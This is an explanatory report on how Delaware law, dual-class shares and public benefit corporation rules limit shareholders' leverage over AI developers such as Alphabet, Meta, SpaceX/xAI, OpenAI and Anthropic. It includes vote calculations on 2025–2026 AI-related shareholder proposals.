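# Dual-Class Shares, Private Ownership and the Limits of Shareholder Leverage over AI Developers

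## How does owning shares give a say in a company?

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It gives its holder a claim on part of the company's profits and value and, usually, a vote at the meetings where shareholders choose the directors and approve a few large decisions. In the simplest arrangement, an investor with 5% of the shares has 5% of the profits and 5% of the votes. Company law does not require this, and most leading AI developers have a different arrangement. Founders control Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. A foundation controls OpenAI. A trust and the founders hold power at Anthropic. Pension funds, asset managers and governments can own a large part of these companies and still be unable to win a vote.

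An investor's economic stake is the share of the company's equity they own, and so their share of its profits and value. Their voting power is the share of all votes they can cast.

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, even if they operate elsewhere, so Delaware's corporate code supplies their default rules. A company can change many of these defaults in its certificate of incorporation, or charter, and add detail in its bylaws, which are internal rules that rank below the charter.

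### What shareholders decide and what the board decides

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. The bylaws or the board also determine who the officers are, and in practice the board hires and fires the chief executive. At an AI developer, then, the directors and the managers they appoint decide how much to spend on data centres, which models to train, how long to test them and when to release them. Shareholders have no right to instruct the company on these decisions, however many shares they own.

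Shareholders vote on directors, mergers, changes to the charter, and proposals from other shareholders, which are mostly advisory. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* requires an annual meeting to elect directors, and a shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to order one if the company is 30 days late in holding it. By default a nominee needs only a plurality, meaning more votes than any rival, so an unopposed nominee can win with a single vote. Most other matters need a majority of the shares present in person or by proxy (an authority to vote on the shareholder's behalf).

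Mergers have a stricter voting rule. The Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* requires approval first from the board and then from the holders of a majority of all outstanding voting stock, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. One exception is that a company does not need its own shareholders' approval if it survives the merger with its charter unchanged and issues new shares amounting to no more than 20% of its existing common stock. This is why a very large company can absorb a small one without a vote of its own shareholders.

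Changes to the charter follow the same order. According to the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board adopts a resolution declaring the change advisable, and a majority of the outstanding votes must then approve it. If the change would harm the rights of a particular class of stock, that class votes separately, even if its shares ordinarily carry no vote. The resolution can also allow the directors to abandon the amendment after the shareholders have approved it, which further limits shareholders' ability to use the charter against a board.

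In both procedures the board must act first. Shareholders can reject a merger or an amendment but cannot start one, so the only way to get a different proposal is to elect different directors. Electing the board is therefore their most important vote, because it gives them indirect control over who becomes chief executive, what strategy the company follows and which questions reach the shareholders. Holders of a majority of the votes can also ordinarily remove a director between elections, with or without a reason.

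A charter can change how shareholders elect and remove directors. It can split the directors into as many as three groups whose terms end in successive years. Shareholders can then, by default, remove a director only for cause, and a new majority holder may need two annual meetings to replace most of the board. The charter can also give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Someone with a single share of the right class can therefore elect most of a board while owning almost none of the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gets its power over the board through this kind of stock.

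### Shares with unequal votes

One share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise, and the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* allows a charter to give a class of stock full, limited or no voting powers. A company with dual-class shares has two or more classes with different numbers of votes per share. Typically the founders keep a class with ten votes a share and the public buys a class with one. The code also lets voting rights depend on outside events, so a charter can include a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a set time or after an event such as a founder's departure.

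How small a stake can control a company this way? Suppose insiders own a fraction *e* of the equity, all of it in shares with *k* votes each, and everybody else's shares have one vote. Count the whole equity as 1. The insiders have *ke* votes and the others have 1 − *e*, so the insiders' voting power is

*ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*).

They hold a majority when their votes outnumber the rest, that is when *ke* > 1 − *e*. Collecting the terms in *e* gives *e*(*k* + 1) > 1, and so

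*e* > 1 / (*k* + 1).

If all shares carry one vote, insiders need more than 50% of the shares to hold a majority of the votes. If insiders' shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, they need just over 1/11, or about 9.1%, so they can sell nine-tenths of the company and still outvote everyone who bought it. The same algebra gives the stake needed for other fractions of the vote. Two-thirds matters because some charters require more than a simple majority for certain changes, and one-third matters because of a legal test described below.

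| Votes per insider share | Stake for one-third of votes | Stake for half of votes | Stake for two-thirds of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 4.8% | 9.1% |

The formula assumes that the insiders vote as one bloc and own all the high-vote shares. If an early investor or a departed co-founder still holds some, the remaining insiders need a larger stake than the formula gives. The formula also counts every vote that could be cast. This is right for mergers and charter changes but too strict for ordinary resolutions, where absent shareholders are not counted. If all the insiders vote and only a fraction *t* of the other votes are cast, the threshold falls to *t*/(*k* + *t*). With ten-vote shares and 80% turnout among the others, that is about 7.4%.

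An AI developer needs a great deal of money, and selling new voting shares to raise it can end a founder's majority, because each new vote dilutes the existing ones. Selling non-voting shares, such as Alphabet's Class C stock, avoids this. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, of which the founders own 100 with ten votes each and the public owns 900 with one vote each. The founders have 10% of the equity and 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 52.6%. If the company sells 250 new one-vote shares, the founders' equity falls to 8% and their voting power to 46.5%, so they lose control. If it sells 250 non-voting shares instead, their equity still falls to 8% but they keep 52.6% of the votes. Even if it sold 1,000 non-voting shares, cutting their equity to 5%, their voting power would not change.

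The board alone decides when to issue new shares and at what price, up to the number the charter authorises. When that number runs out, the charter may let a majority of all votes raise it, so a controller with a majority can approve the increase without other shareholders. Buyers of non-voting stock keep a few rights, such as notice of a merger and a separate class vote on charter changes that would harm them, but their shares carry no vote in the election of directors.

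A controller is a person or body able to decide shareholder votes or elect most of the board. Delaware's statutory definition of a controlling stockholder is similar. It covers anyone who has a majority of the votes in director elections or the right to put a majority of the directors in place. It also covers a holder of at least a third of the votes who has authority over the management of the business, if the votes and authority together give power equivalent to a majority. In the table above, a chief executive with ten-vote shares holds a third of the votes with less than 5% of the equity.

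Stock exchanges define control more narrowly than Delaware law does, so a company can have a controller under Delaware law without being a "controlled company" under exchange rules. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE, 2026) defines a controlled company as a listed company in which an individual, a group or another company holds more than 50% of the voting power for the election of directors. Such a company may skip some of the exchange's board rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent.

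The law counts the votes of outside shareholders, meaning all shareholders other than the controller, separately in one area. When a controller does a deal with the company, or takes a benefit from it that other shareholders do not share, those shareholders may sue. The controller can block such claims in advance by winning a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders. For most deals, however, the code lets the controller get approval from a committee of disinterested directors instead. A deal that takes the company private needs both approvals to get this protection, and without both it has to be fair. Outside shareholders therefore have a veto in this area mostly when the controller chooses to give them one.

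### Shareholder proposals and how to read the result

A shareholder proposal is a resolution that a shareholder puts on the annual meeting's ballot. It is usually advisory, or "precatory". The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes precatory proposals as those that recommend or request an action, as distinct from proposed bylaw amendments. A board may lawfully ignore a precatory proposal even if it wins 90% of the vote.

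These proposals are cheap to make because of Rule 14a-8, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, introduced in 1942. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*, a qualifying shareholder can require the company to print an eligible proposal in its proxy statement and on its proxy card. The company sends these papers to every shareholder before the meeting, so the proponent doesn't pay for mailing.

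That route may soon close, because the SEC proposed on 16 September 2026 to abolish the rule. In its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC argues that the rule exceeds its statutory authority and that state law and companies' own documents should settle the matter. The law firm A&O Shearman calls this rationale startling. It argues in *Filling The Void* (2026) that if the rule is unlawful now, it has presumably been unlawful for many decades, and that a court will probably have to decide. Another law firm, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, still thinks adoption is likely because every sitting commissioner is a Republican appointee (*SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements*, 2026). The comment period ended on 20 November, and A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) puts the final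 versions of the Commission's pending rules in early 2027.

Without the rule, a shareholder could still raise a permissible proposal at the meeting, but would generally have to prepare and send separate proxy papers unless state law or the company's governing documents gave a right to have it included in the company's proxy papers. A companion change would weaken this option by letting the company vote the proxies it holds on the omitted proposal as it saw fit, regardless of the proponent's efforts to collect votes. Shareholders could prevent this for their own proxies by ticking a box.

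SEC staff used to send "no-action" letters to companies that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal under Rule 14a-8, saying that the staff would not recommend enforcement if they did. In November 2025 the staff stopped giving substantive answers. *SEC Further Modifies Its Rule 14a-8 Response Process* (Grannis, Mainoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that they stopped answering at all on 14 August 2026. Companies now decide for themselves whether to leave a proposal out, and a proponent who disagrees has to go to court.

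For a proposal that does reach the ballot at a controlled company, the headline result says little, since the controller's votes swamp it. The useful figure is outside support, the share of votes cast by outside shareholders that favoured the proposal. Suppose a controller casts 60% of the votes, all against, and the company reports 15% in favour. The 15 points must all have come from the 40 that outsiders cast, so outside support is 15/40, or 37.5%. In general, if the controller casts a fraction *c* of the votes against a proposal and overall support is *s*,

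outside support = *s* / (1 − *c*).

In this example, the reported figure could not have exceeded 40% even if every outsider had voted yes. If the controller had backed the proposal, the formula would be (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) instead.

This calculation makes two assumptions that may not hold. The first concerns turnout, because *c* is the controller's share of the votes cast, whereas company filings usually give its share of the votes outstanding. Suppose the controller has 60 of 100 votes and uses them all, while outsiders use only 30 of their 40. Then 90 votes are cast, 15% of them is 13.5, and outside support is 13.5/30, or 45%. Using 60% for *c* would give 37.5%. This method understates outside support whenever the controller votes in full and outsiders do not.

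The other assumption is about who counts as an insider and how the insiders voted. Directors and executives outside the controlling bloc may also hold votes. If they cast 5 points in the original example, all against, and the analyst excludes them along with the controller, support among the remaining holders rises to 15/35, or 42.9%. If those 5 points were in favour, perhaps from a dissenting co-founder, support falls to 10/35, or 28.6%. Companies report vote totals, not each insider's ballot, so an outside-support figure is an estimate unless the controller has made its vote public. Abstentions are a smaller complication. Delaware's default rule counts them as shares present, so they have the same effect as votes against, while many published percentages leave them out.

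### What the directors of a public benefit corporation owe

Once in office, the directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately aim at value for the stockholders. Anthropic and OpenAI are instead public benefit corporations (PBCs), which the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines as for-profit companies intended to produce a public benefit and to operate responsibly and sustainably. A PBC's charter must name at least one specific benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit with the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

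The duty to balance is binding but loose. A director's balancing decision satisfies it if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The statute sets no weights for the interests being balanced. Directors also owe no duty under it to members of the public on account of their interest in the benefit, so somebody whom an AI system harms cannot sue the board for neglecting the mission. Stockholders can sue if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed PBC, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a company worth $500 billion, they would need a $10 billion holding if it is unlisted but only $2 million if it is listed, which a small city's pension fund might have. At least every two years, the company must also give stockholders a statement of the board's objectives for the benefit and its progress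 towards them, but it need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

The first court decision on these duties came on 29 July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook ruled in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the facts. A privately held public benefit corporation needed money and turned to two existing investors, one of which had two designees on the board. An independent committee of directors negotiated the terms, which gave the investors convertible debt that would raise their ownership from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing among other things that the committee had not properly tested the market for a better offer.

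When control of an ordinary company is sold, the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 case, requires directors to seek the best value reasonably available to stockholders. Courts also examine more closely than usual whether the directors acted reasonably in doing so. The vice chancellor held that directors of a PBC must have a different aim, because they balance three interests and cannot seek only the highest price. The court then applied the statutory safe harbour and dismissed the claims. The plaintiffs had complained about their own financial interests and had not challenged the committee's balancing as a whole.

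So PBC directors may, for example, reject the highest bidder on grounds of mission, and a court will probably not intervene if they were informed and had no conflict of interest. The case does not settle the opposite claim, that a board put profit ahead of the company's stated benefit, but the wording of the safe harbour suggests that such a plaintiff would struggle too. The PBC form gives directors more discretion, but how they use it still depends on who elected them.

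### Public funds and the levers besides voting

A public fund is a state-owned investor. Some are public pension funds, which invest to pay for the retirement of teachers, police officers and other government workers. Others are sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's savings, often from oil or trade surpluses. Their votes count the same as private investors' votes, so a controlling shareholder can outvote them just as easily.

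Besides voting, any shareholder can talk to the company, in private or in public, which investors call engagement. A shareholder can also use a proposal to start negotiations. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026), the SEC takes the high rate at which proponents withdraw their proposals as a sign that many use the rule to reach a compromise with management. A shareholder can seek publicity, for example by writing an open letter or by announcing before the meeting how it will vote and why. It can sue over a controller's dealings with the company, over how a PBC balances competing interests, or over access to the ballot. The comptroller of New York State, who is trustee of the state's pension fund, sued over access to the ballot in March 2026 after the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club left out a proposal on deforestation. JD Supra's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation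 Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* describes this suit and several like it. Existing shareholders can also sell their shares, and prospective investors can refuse to buy, in a private funding round or at a stock-market listing, or ask for better terms.

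## Who controls Alphabet and Meta, and how do their other shareholders vote on AI?

Alphabet owns Google and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and trains its own AI models. Both are publicly traded Delaware companies whose founders hold a class of stock with ten votes per share. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have 52.7% of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg has 60.8% at Meta.

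### What the founders own and how many votes it gives them

These figures come from the proxy statements the companies sent to shareholders in April 2026. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) gives share counts for 6 April, and Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) gives them for 1 April. Alphabet's Class C share count instead comes from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data from SEC filings.

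| Class of stock | Shares (millions) | Votes per share | Share of equity | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet Class A | 5,824 | 1 | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| Alphabet Class B | 836 | 10 | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| Alphabet Class C | 5,456 | 0 | 45.0% | 0% |
| Meta Class A | 2,196 | 1 | 86.5% | 39.1% |
| Meta Class B | 342 | 10 | 13.5% | 60.9% |

Zuckerberg controls 99.8% of Meta's Class B stock, some of it through trusts and holding companies. Together with a small number of Class A shares, this amounts to 13.5% of the equity. The formula for voting power, with *k* = 10 and *e* = 0.135, gives about 60.9% of the votes, almost exactly the figure Meta reports.

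Alphabet's table of large holders leaves out Class C shares, so it gives only a minimum for each founder's economic stake. Page's 389 million Class B shares are 3.2% of all Alphabet's shares and carry 27.4% of the votes. Brin's 359 million are 3.0% and carry 25.3%. If each man also owned as many Class C shares as Class B shares, their stakes would be about 6.4% and 5.9%, and their votes would not change.

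For Alphabet, *e* in the formula has to be the founders' share of the voting stock alone, because Class C shares have no votes. Page and Brin own 11.2% of the Class A and Class B shares combined, which is above the 9.1% threshold for a majority. The formula gives them 55.9% of the votes. They actually have 52.7%, because the formula counts one vote a share for everyone else, and other people own about 88 million Class B shares. One of them is John Doerr, a venture capitalist on Alphabet's board, who has 1.6% of the votes.

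Neither Page nor Brin has a majority of Alphabet's votes alone, so they control the company only if they vote together. Their margin is also thinner than Zuckerberg's at Meta. When a founder sells a Class B share, the founders lose ten votes and the total falls by nine. Page and Brin could together sell about 71 million Class B shares, less than a tenth of what they hold, before losing their joint majority. Zuckerberg could sell about 111 million, roughly a third of his. Alphabet's sale of new stock in 2026 was expected to lower Class B's share of the votes only from 58.9% to 58.8%.

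### When the extra votes end

At both companies, a Class B share generally becomes an ordinary Class A share when its owner sells or transfers it, with exceptions such as some transfers for estate planning. Owners can also choose to convert their shares. Public investors therefore cannot buy the extra votes, and each time a founder sells Class B shares, every remaining vote counts for slightly more.

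A founder's death would affect control differently at the two companies. Under Alphabet's charter, a holder's Class B shares convert when the holder dies, except that one founder can leave voting control of his shares to the other for up to nine months. If nothing else had changed, the survivor would then have about a third of the votes, which is less than a majority but may still meet Delaware's one-third test for a controller. When Meta, then called Facebook, went public in 2012, it warned investors that Zuckerberg could pass control to a chosen successor at his death.

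The founders' extra votes at Alphabet and Meta have no time limit and do not depend on the founders running the business. Page and Brin gave up their executive posts at Alphabet in 2019, but they remain directors and still hold a majority of the votes.

### Alphabet's non-voting shares and Meta's failed attempt to issue them

In 2012, Google announced a plan to issue Class C shares, which carry no votes. Years of paying employees and buying companies with Class A shares had reduced the founders' voting power, and using Class C shares instead would stop this. The plan passed because of the founders' own votes. According to a shareholder proposal printed by Alphabet in 2026, the other shareholders voted against it. Some of them sued, and Google settled in 2013, shortly before trial. In 2014 it gave every shareholder one Class C share for each share they owned. Under the settlement, it later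 paid Class C holders more than $500 million because their shares had traded below the voting shares.

Alphabet now pays its staff in Class C shares. At the 2026 meeting, shareholders approved its request for another 200 million shares for this purpose.

Facebook tried something similar in 2016. Zuckerberg had pledged to give away almost all his shares during his lifetime, and a dividend of non-voting stock would have let him do so while keeping control. Shareholders sued here too, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before a trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify. The lawsuit therefore stopped a plan that outside shareholders could not have voted down. But the plan would also have ended Zuckerberg's extra votes, in most circumstances, if he left the company's leadership, and Meta has no such sunset clause today.

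### What shareholders have asked for on AI

Most of the proposals on AI at the two companies have asked for a report. The one closest to the usual concerns of AI safety asked Alphabet in 2026 to make its audit committee formally responsible for overseeing the development and deployment of AI, including risks to users' human rights. The Shareholder Association for Research & Education, acting for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, filed the proposal and pointed out that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from the charters of two board committees in October 2025. Alphabet replied that the whole board oversees AI and that a Risk and Compliance Committee, also created in October 2025, helps where needed.

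*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats the new committee as a sign that this proposal influenced the company. That seems wrong, because the proposal criticises the October reorganisation, which can hardly have been a concession to it.

Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, asked Alphabet for an outside assessment of what more it could do about false information from its AI products. It cited a finding by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, that Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time. Alphabet gave a more detailed answer than most, saying that its staff had run more than 350 adversarial testing exercises in 2025, that it puts invisible watermarks in AI-generated content, and that it works with outside evaluators such as Apollo Research. In 2024, shareholders had also asked Alphabet for a report on AI misinformation.

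The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, submitted nearly the same proposal to Alphabet and Meta in 2026. The group asked for a yearly report on the risks of improperly using outside data, such as personal information gathered online or copyrighted work, to build and run AI systems. Alphabet answered that its existing AI and data frameworks cover these risks. Meta answered that it already reviews them internally, explains its use of data in its privacy policy, and has a board committee in charge.

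Three further proposals were less directly about AI. Zevin Asset Management (2026) asked Alphabet for a report on gaps in its protection of customer and user data, including data in Google Cloud. Inspire Investing asked Alphabet how its water use, as it expands AI, fits its duty to maximise shareholder value. Meta's shareholders voted on a data protection assessment of its AI chatbots. The boards opposed all three, as they did every other shareholder proposal on the two ballots.

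In 2025, Alphabet's ballot included the same data proposal, one on AI-driven advertising and human rights, and one on discrimination by generative AI. Another proposal, on human rights due diligence in conflict zones, came closest to addressing military use.

### How the outside votes divided

Companies report annual meeting results to the SEC under item 5.07 of Form 8-K. Meta's form also gives the number of Class B shares present, so outside support can be estimated with much less guesswork. The calculation below, for the AI data proposal, uses figures from Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

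Shareholders cast 503,719,383 votes for the proposal and 4,446,931,952 against, so reported support was 10.2%. The meeting had 342,307,492 Class B shares present, with ten votes each, or 3,423,074,920 votes. Nearly all of them were Zuckerberg's. Taking these from the votes against leaves 1,023,857,032 outside votes against, and so

outside support = 503,719,383 / (503,719,383 + 1,023,857,032) = 33.0%.

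Meta does not publish Zuckerberg's ballot, but the vote totals show that he opposed the proposal. He had about 3.4 billion votes, and only 504 million votes were cast in favour, with 18 million abstentions, so nearly all of his votes must have gone against it. The totals also show why turnout matters, as warned earlier. Zuckerberg's side cast 69.1% of the votes on this proposal, well above his 60.8% of the votes outstanding. Using 60.8% would have put outside support at only 26%.

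The table applies the same method to the other proposals and leaves out abstentions. The 2026 Alphabet figures are based on the 8-K vote totals reported in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* and on the assumption that all Class B holders voted with the board. The 2025 figures are rougher because they are based on the rounded counts in TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-Elect Entire Board* and on an estimate by the filers of another 2025 proposal, which implies that outsiders cast about 3.9 billion votes.

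| Meeting | Subject of the proposal | Reported support | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet 2025 | AI-driven advertising and human rights | 14.3% | about 46% |
| Alphabet 2025 | Use of outside data in AI | 12.4% | about 39% |
| Alphabet 2025 | Discrimination by generative AI | 0.5% | about 1% |
| Alphabet 2026 | Use of outside data in AI | 12.3% | 38.2% |
| Alphabet 2026 | AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.9% |
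| Alphabet 2026 | Privacy of user and customer data | 6.0% | 18.7% |
| Alphabet 2026 | Audit committee oversight of AI | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| Alphabet 2026 | Water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Meta 2026 | Use of outside data in AI | 10.2% | 33.0% |
| Meta 2026 | Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.4% |

Others have done parts of this calculation and got similar results. *Google's AI Misinformation Risk*, from Open MIC, a campaign group that supported Vancity's proposal, also gives 28.9% for the misinformation proposal. The 2025 proposal on conflict zones won 562 million votes, which would be about 14% of the outside vote.

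None of the ten proposals in the table won a majority of outside votes. The founders' extra votes made the margins of defeat much larger but did not cause the defeats. Even without those extra votes, an investor who wanted Alphabet or Meta to be more careful with AI would have had to persuade many more pension funds and asset managers.

Outside shareholders do not defer to management on everything. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that only 40.7% of the votes outside Class B approved Alphabet's executive pay. At Meta, outside shareholders withheld about 56% of their votes from one director, John Elkann, who still won his seat. So low support for an AI proposal probably reflects their view of that proposal, or of AI proposals in general, more than a habit of deferring to management.

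A vote against a proposal for more AI reporting may only mean that an investor finds the existing disclosures adequate. Even someone who worries a great deal about AI could think that another corporate report is a waste of time. Alphabet also counts a signed proxy with no instruction as a vote against a shareholder proposal, so some of the opposition comes from inattention.

Shareholders' reasons for voting in favour are just as mixed. The data proposal covers privacy and copyright, but an investor could support it for purely commercial reasons, because it also includes arguments that careful developers will earn consumers' trust and that Meta's place in the AI race is at stake. In the 2025 proposal on discrimination, whose text is in PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI at Google Inc*, the filers objected that developers use policies on misinformation and hate speech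 to censor opinions on subjects like abortion and women's sports. Vancity wanted Alphabet to do more about false content, while these filers thought such efforts already went too far, yet a tally would count both as "AI proposals". *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* gives a total of 3.3 billion votes for four AI proposals, but this may count the same shares more than once, because they could be voted for all four.

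None of the requests described here was for a company to delay a model, publish particular safety tests or give outsiders power over a release, so the votes are weak evidence of how shareholders would respond to such a request. The oversight proposal, which came closest to asking for a change in how Alphabet governs AI, got 11.6% of the outside vote. If anything, that is a reason not to assume shareholders would support a stronger request.

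Founders' votes can also keep a proposal off later ballots. As long as Rule 14a-8 remains in force, a company can leave out a proposal on much the same subject as a recent one that won less than 5% of the vote the first time, 15% the second time, or 25% on a third or later attempt. The percentages include the controller's votes. On the 2026 figures, an Alphabet proposal needs about 16% outside support to reach 5%, about 47% to reach 15%, and about 78% to reach 25%. The oversight proposal fell short of 5%. The data proposal has fallen short of 15% in both of its votes at Alphabet, though more than a third of outsiders supported it. At a company with one vote per share, either result would have been enough to bring it back.

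### The proposals for one vote per share

Outside shareholders are far more united about the voting structure. In 2026 the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, a private investment firm, asked the boards of Alphabet and Meta to plan a move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years. Mercy Investment Services joined the request at Alphabet. The same request had been on both companies' ballots in 2025.

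| Meeting | Reported support | Outside support |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet 2025 | 30.7% | 98% (filers' estimate) |
| Alphabet 2026 | 31.1% | 96.4% |
| Meta 2025 | not given here | 88% (filers' estimate) |
| Meta 2026 | 26.5% | 85.4% |

Alphabet's 96.4% is based on the assumption that all Class B holders are insiders who voted no. If only Page and Brin count as the controllers, and the other Class B holders count as outsiders, support falls to about 79%. This problem doesn't affect Meta's figure, since Zuckerberg owns nearly all its Class B stock. Roughly 30% of the Class A shares at each company were not voted on the question. Even if all of those had been voted against, support would have been about 66% of Alphabet's Class A shares and 60% of Meta's.

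Alphabet argued that its share structure protects it from short-term pressure and lets it pursue large projects, such as its work on AI. Meta made a similar case and said that various studies find no harm to performance, a claim that researchers dispute. Both boards also pointed to their independent directors, but the founders' votes elect those directors, which weakens that safeguard.

The founders could block a move to one vote per share even if they lost their overall majority. Taking nine votes from every Class B share would harm that class, so its holders would vote on the amendment separately. Page and Brin own about 89% of Class B at Alphabet, and Zuckerberg owns 99.8% at Meta. The companies will therefore adopt one vote per share only if the founders want it or have sold or converted their shares.

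Public funds had the more modest aim at Meta in 2026 of getting clearer voting results. The treasurer of Illinois, as trustee of the Bright Directions college savings programme, was the lead filer of a proposal that Meta publish its voting results separately for Class A and Class B, and a Schroders fund co-filed it. In an open letter a month before the meeting, the Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged other shareholders to vote for the proposal. Illinois's position on the vote is therefore public, although the 8-K never shows how individual shareholders voted.

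Meta replied that shareholders can already work out what they need from the figures it discloses, and that few companies with several classes of stock publish such results. The first point is nearly true of Meta, as the calculation above shows, but much less true of Alphabet. The proposal failed, with 20.1% of all votes and 64.9% of the outside vote.

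## What say do shareholders have in SpaceX, the owner of xAI?

Investors can no longer buy shares in xAI alone. Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models, reached the stock market as part of SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, after two mergers between businesses he controlled. xAI bought X Holdings, the owner of the social network X, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Wikipedia's *Initial public offering of SpaceX* puts xAI's value in the second deal at about $125 billion and SpaceX's at close to $1 trillion, which would make xAI about a ninth of the combined company.

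SpaceX then sold shares to the public at $135 each, and trading began on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026. The sale raised about $85.7 billion after costs, including the extra shares bought by the underwriters (the banks that handle the sale). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last draft of the prospectus before pricing, lists AI computing first among the uses for the money. A fund that wants a say over Grok now has to own part of a company that also launches rockets, sells satellite internet and rents computing capacity to Anthropic.

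Press reports in 2025 said that xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's PBC, and dropped that status in 2024. If so, xAI gave up its public-benefit commitment before either merger. Outside investors probably lost little, because the status gives shareholders no extra votes.

### How many votes Musk has

The public's Class A shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten. The final prospectus puts Musk's share of the votes at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the underwriters take their extra shares, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). The underwriters took them, so the figure for the listing is 82.3%.

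The share counts in the last draft, which had the same price and offering size, reproduce the 82.4%. Leaving out his options, Musk owns 0.849 billion Class A shares and 5.219 billion Class B shares. All shareholders together own 7.380 billion and 5.696 billion. His voting power is therefore

(0.849 + 10 × 5.219) / (7.380 + 10 × 5.696) = 53.04 / 64.34 = 82.4%.

Other figures are in circulation, mostly because people count different shares.

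| Musk's voting power | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 79% | Press figure from before the listing, basis unclear |
| 82.3% | Shares outstanding after the sale, with the underwriters' extra shares |
| 82.4% | The same, without the underwriters' extra shares |
| 84.4% | Shares after the sale, plus Musk's options on 350 million Class B shares |
| 85.1% | Shares before the sale, plus the same options |

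The two highest figures come from the prospectus's table of large holders, which under SEC rules counts options a person can exercise within 60 days as shares they already own. Musk's options would give him 3.5 billion more votes, but he didn't have those votes at the listing. National Law Review (2026) still used 85.1% after trading began.

The table also uses share counts from 1 May, while the prospectus's headline figure matches those from 31 March. The number of Class B shares fell by about 93 million between these dates. Applying the headline method to the 1 May counts gives 83.4%, so the headline figure may be about one percentage point too low.

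The 79% figure appeared in April 2026 in The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control*, along with an economic stake of 42%. The 79% may exclude 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which Musk can vote now but will keep only if he meets performance and other conditions. Without those shares, he had about 42% of the equity and 80% of the votes before the sale.

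These restricted shares carry about a fifth of all the votes at SpaceX. National Law Review describes a January 2026 grant to Musk of one billion performance-based shares, which vest only if Mars is colonised. Executives ordinarily receive performance awards after achieving the results, but Musk can vote these shares before they vest. His economic stake after the listing was about 46% with the restricted shares and about 40% without them.

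### Who elects the board, and who can remove Musk

Class B holders, voting alone, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up to a whole number. On a board of eight, that would be five. All shareholders together elect the rest, so Musk's overall majority decides those seats too. Class B's separate right adds nothing to his power today, but it would matter a great deal if he sold most of his stock.

A Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, as at Alphabet and Meta. The right to elect 51% of the board lasts as long as a single Class B share exists, and whoever holds most of the remaining Class B shares can use it. On the 1 May count, people other than Musk held about 384 million Class B shares. Musk could therefore sell all his shares except slightly more than 384 million Class B shares and still choose most of the board, with 2.9% of the company's equity and about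 19% of the combined votes. If the other holders sold too, he would need even fewer shares.

Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as SpaceX's chief executive, chairman or director, and he has about 93% of them. At other companies with dual-class shares, boards typically keep the formal power to remove a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Alphabet's board, for example, could dismiss a chief executive the founders liked, though the founders could then replace the board. SpaceX's directors could not dismiss Musk even if they all agreed that he was mishandling the risks of xAI's models.

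The extra votes have no expiry date. Class B shares keep their ten votes after some transfers to family members and trusts and for estate or succession planning, so the extra votes can remain in force after Musk's death. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. It has also authorised 10 billion non-voting Class C shares, which it can use to raise money or pay staff without diluting his votes, though none were outstanding at the listing.

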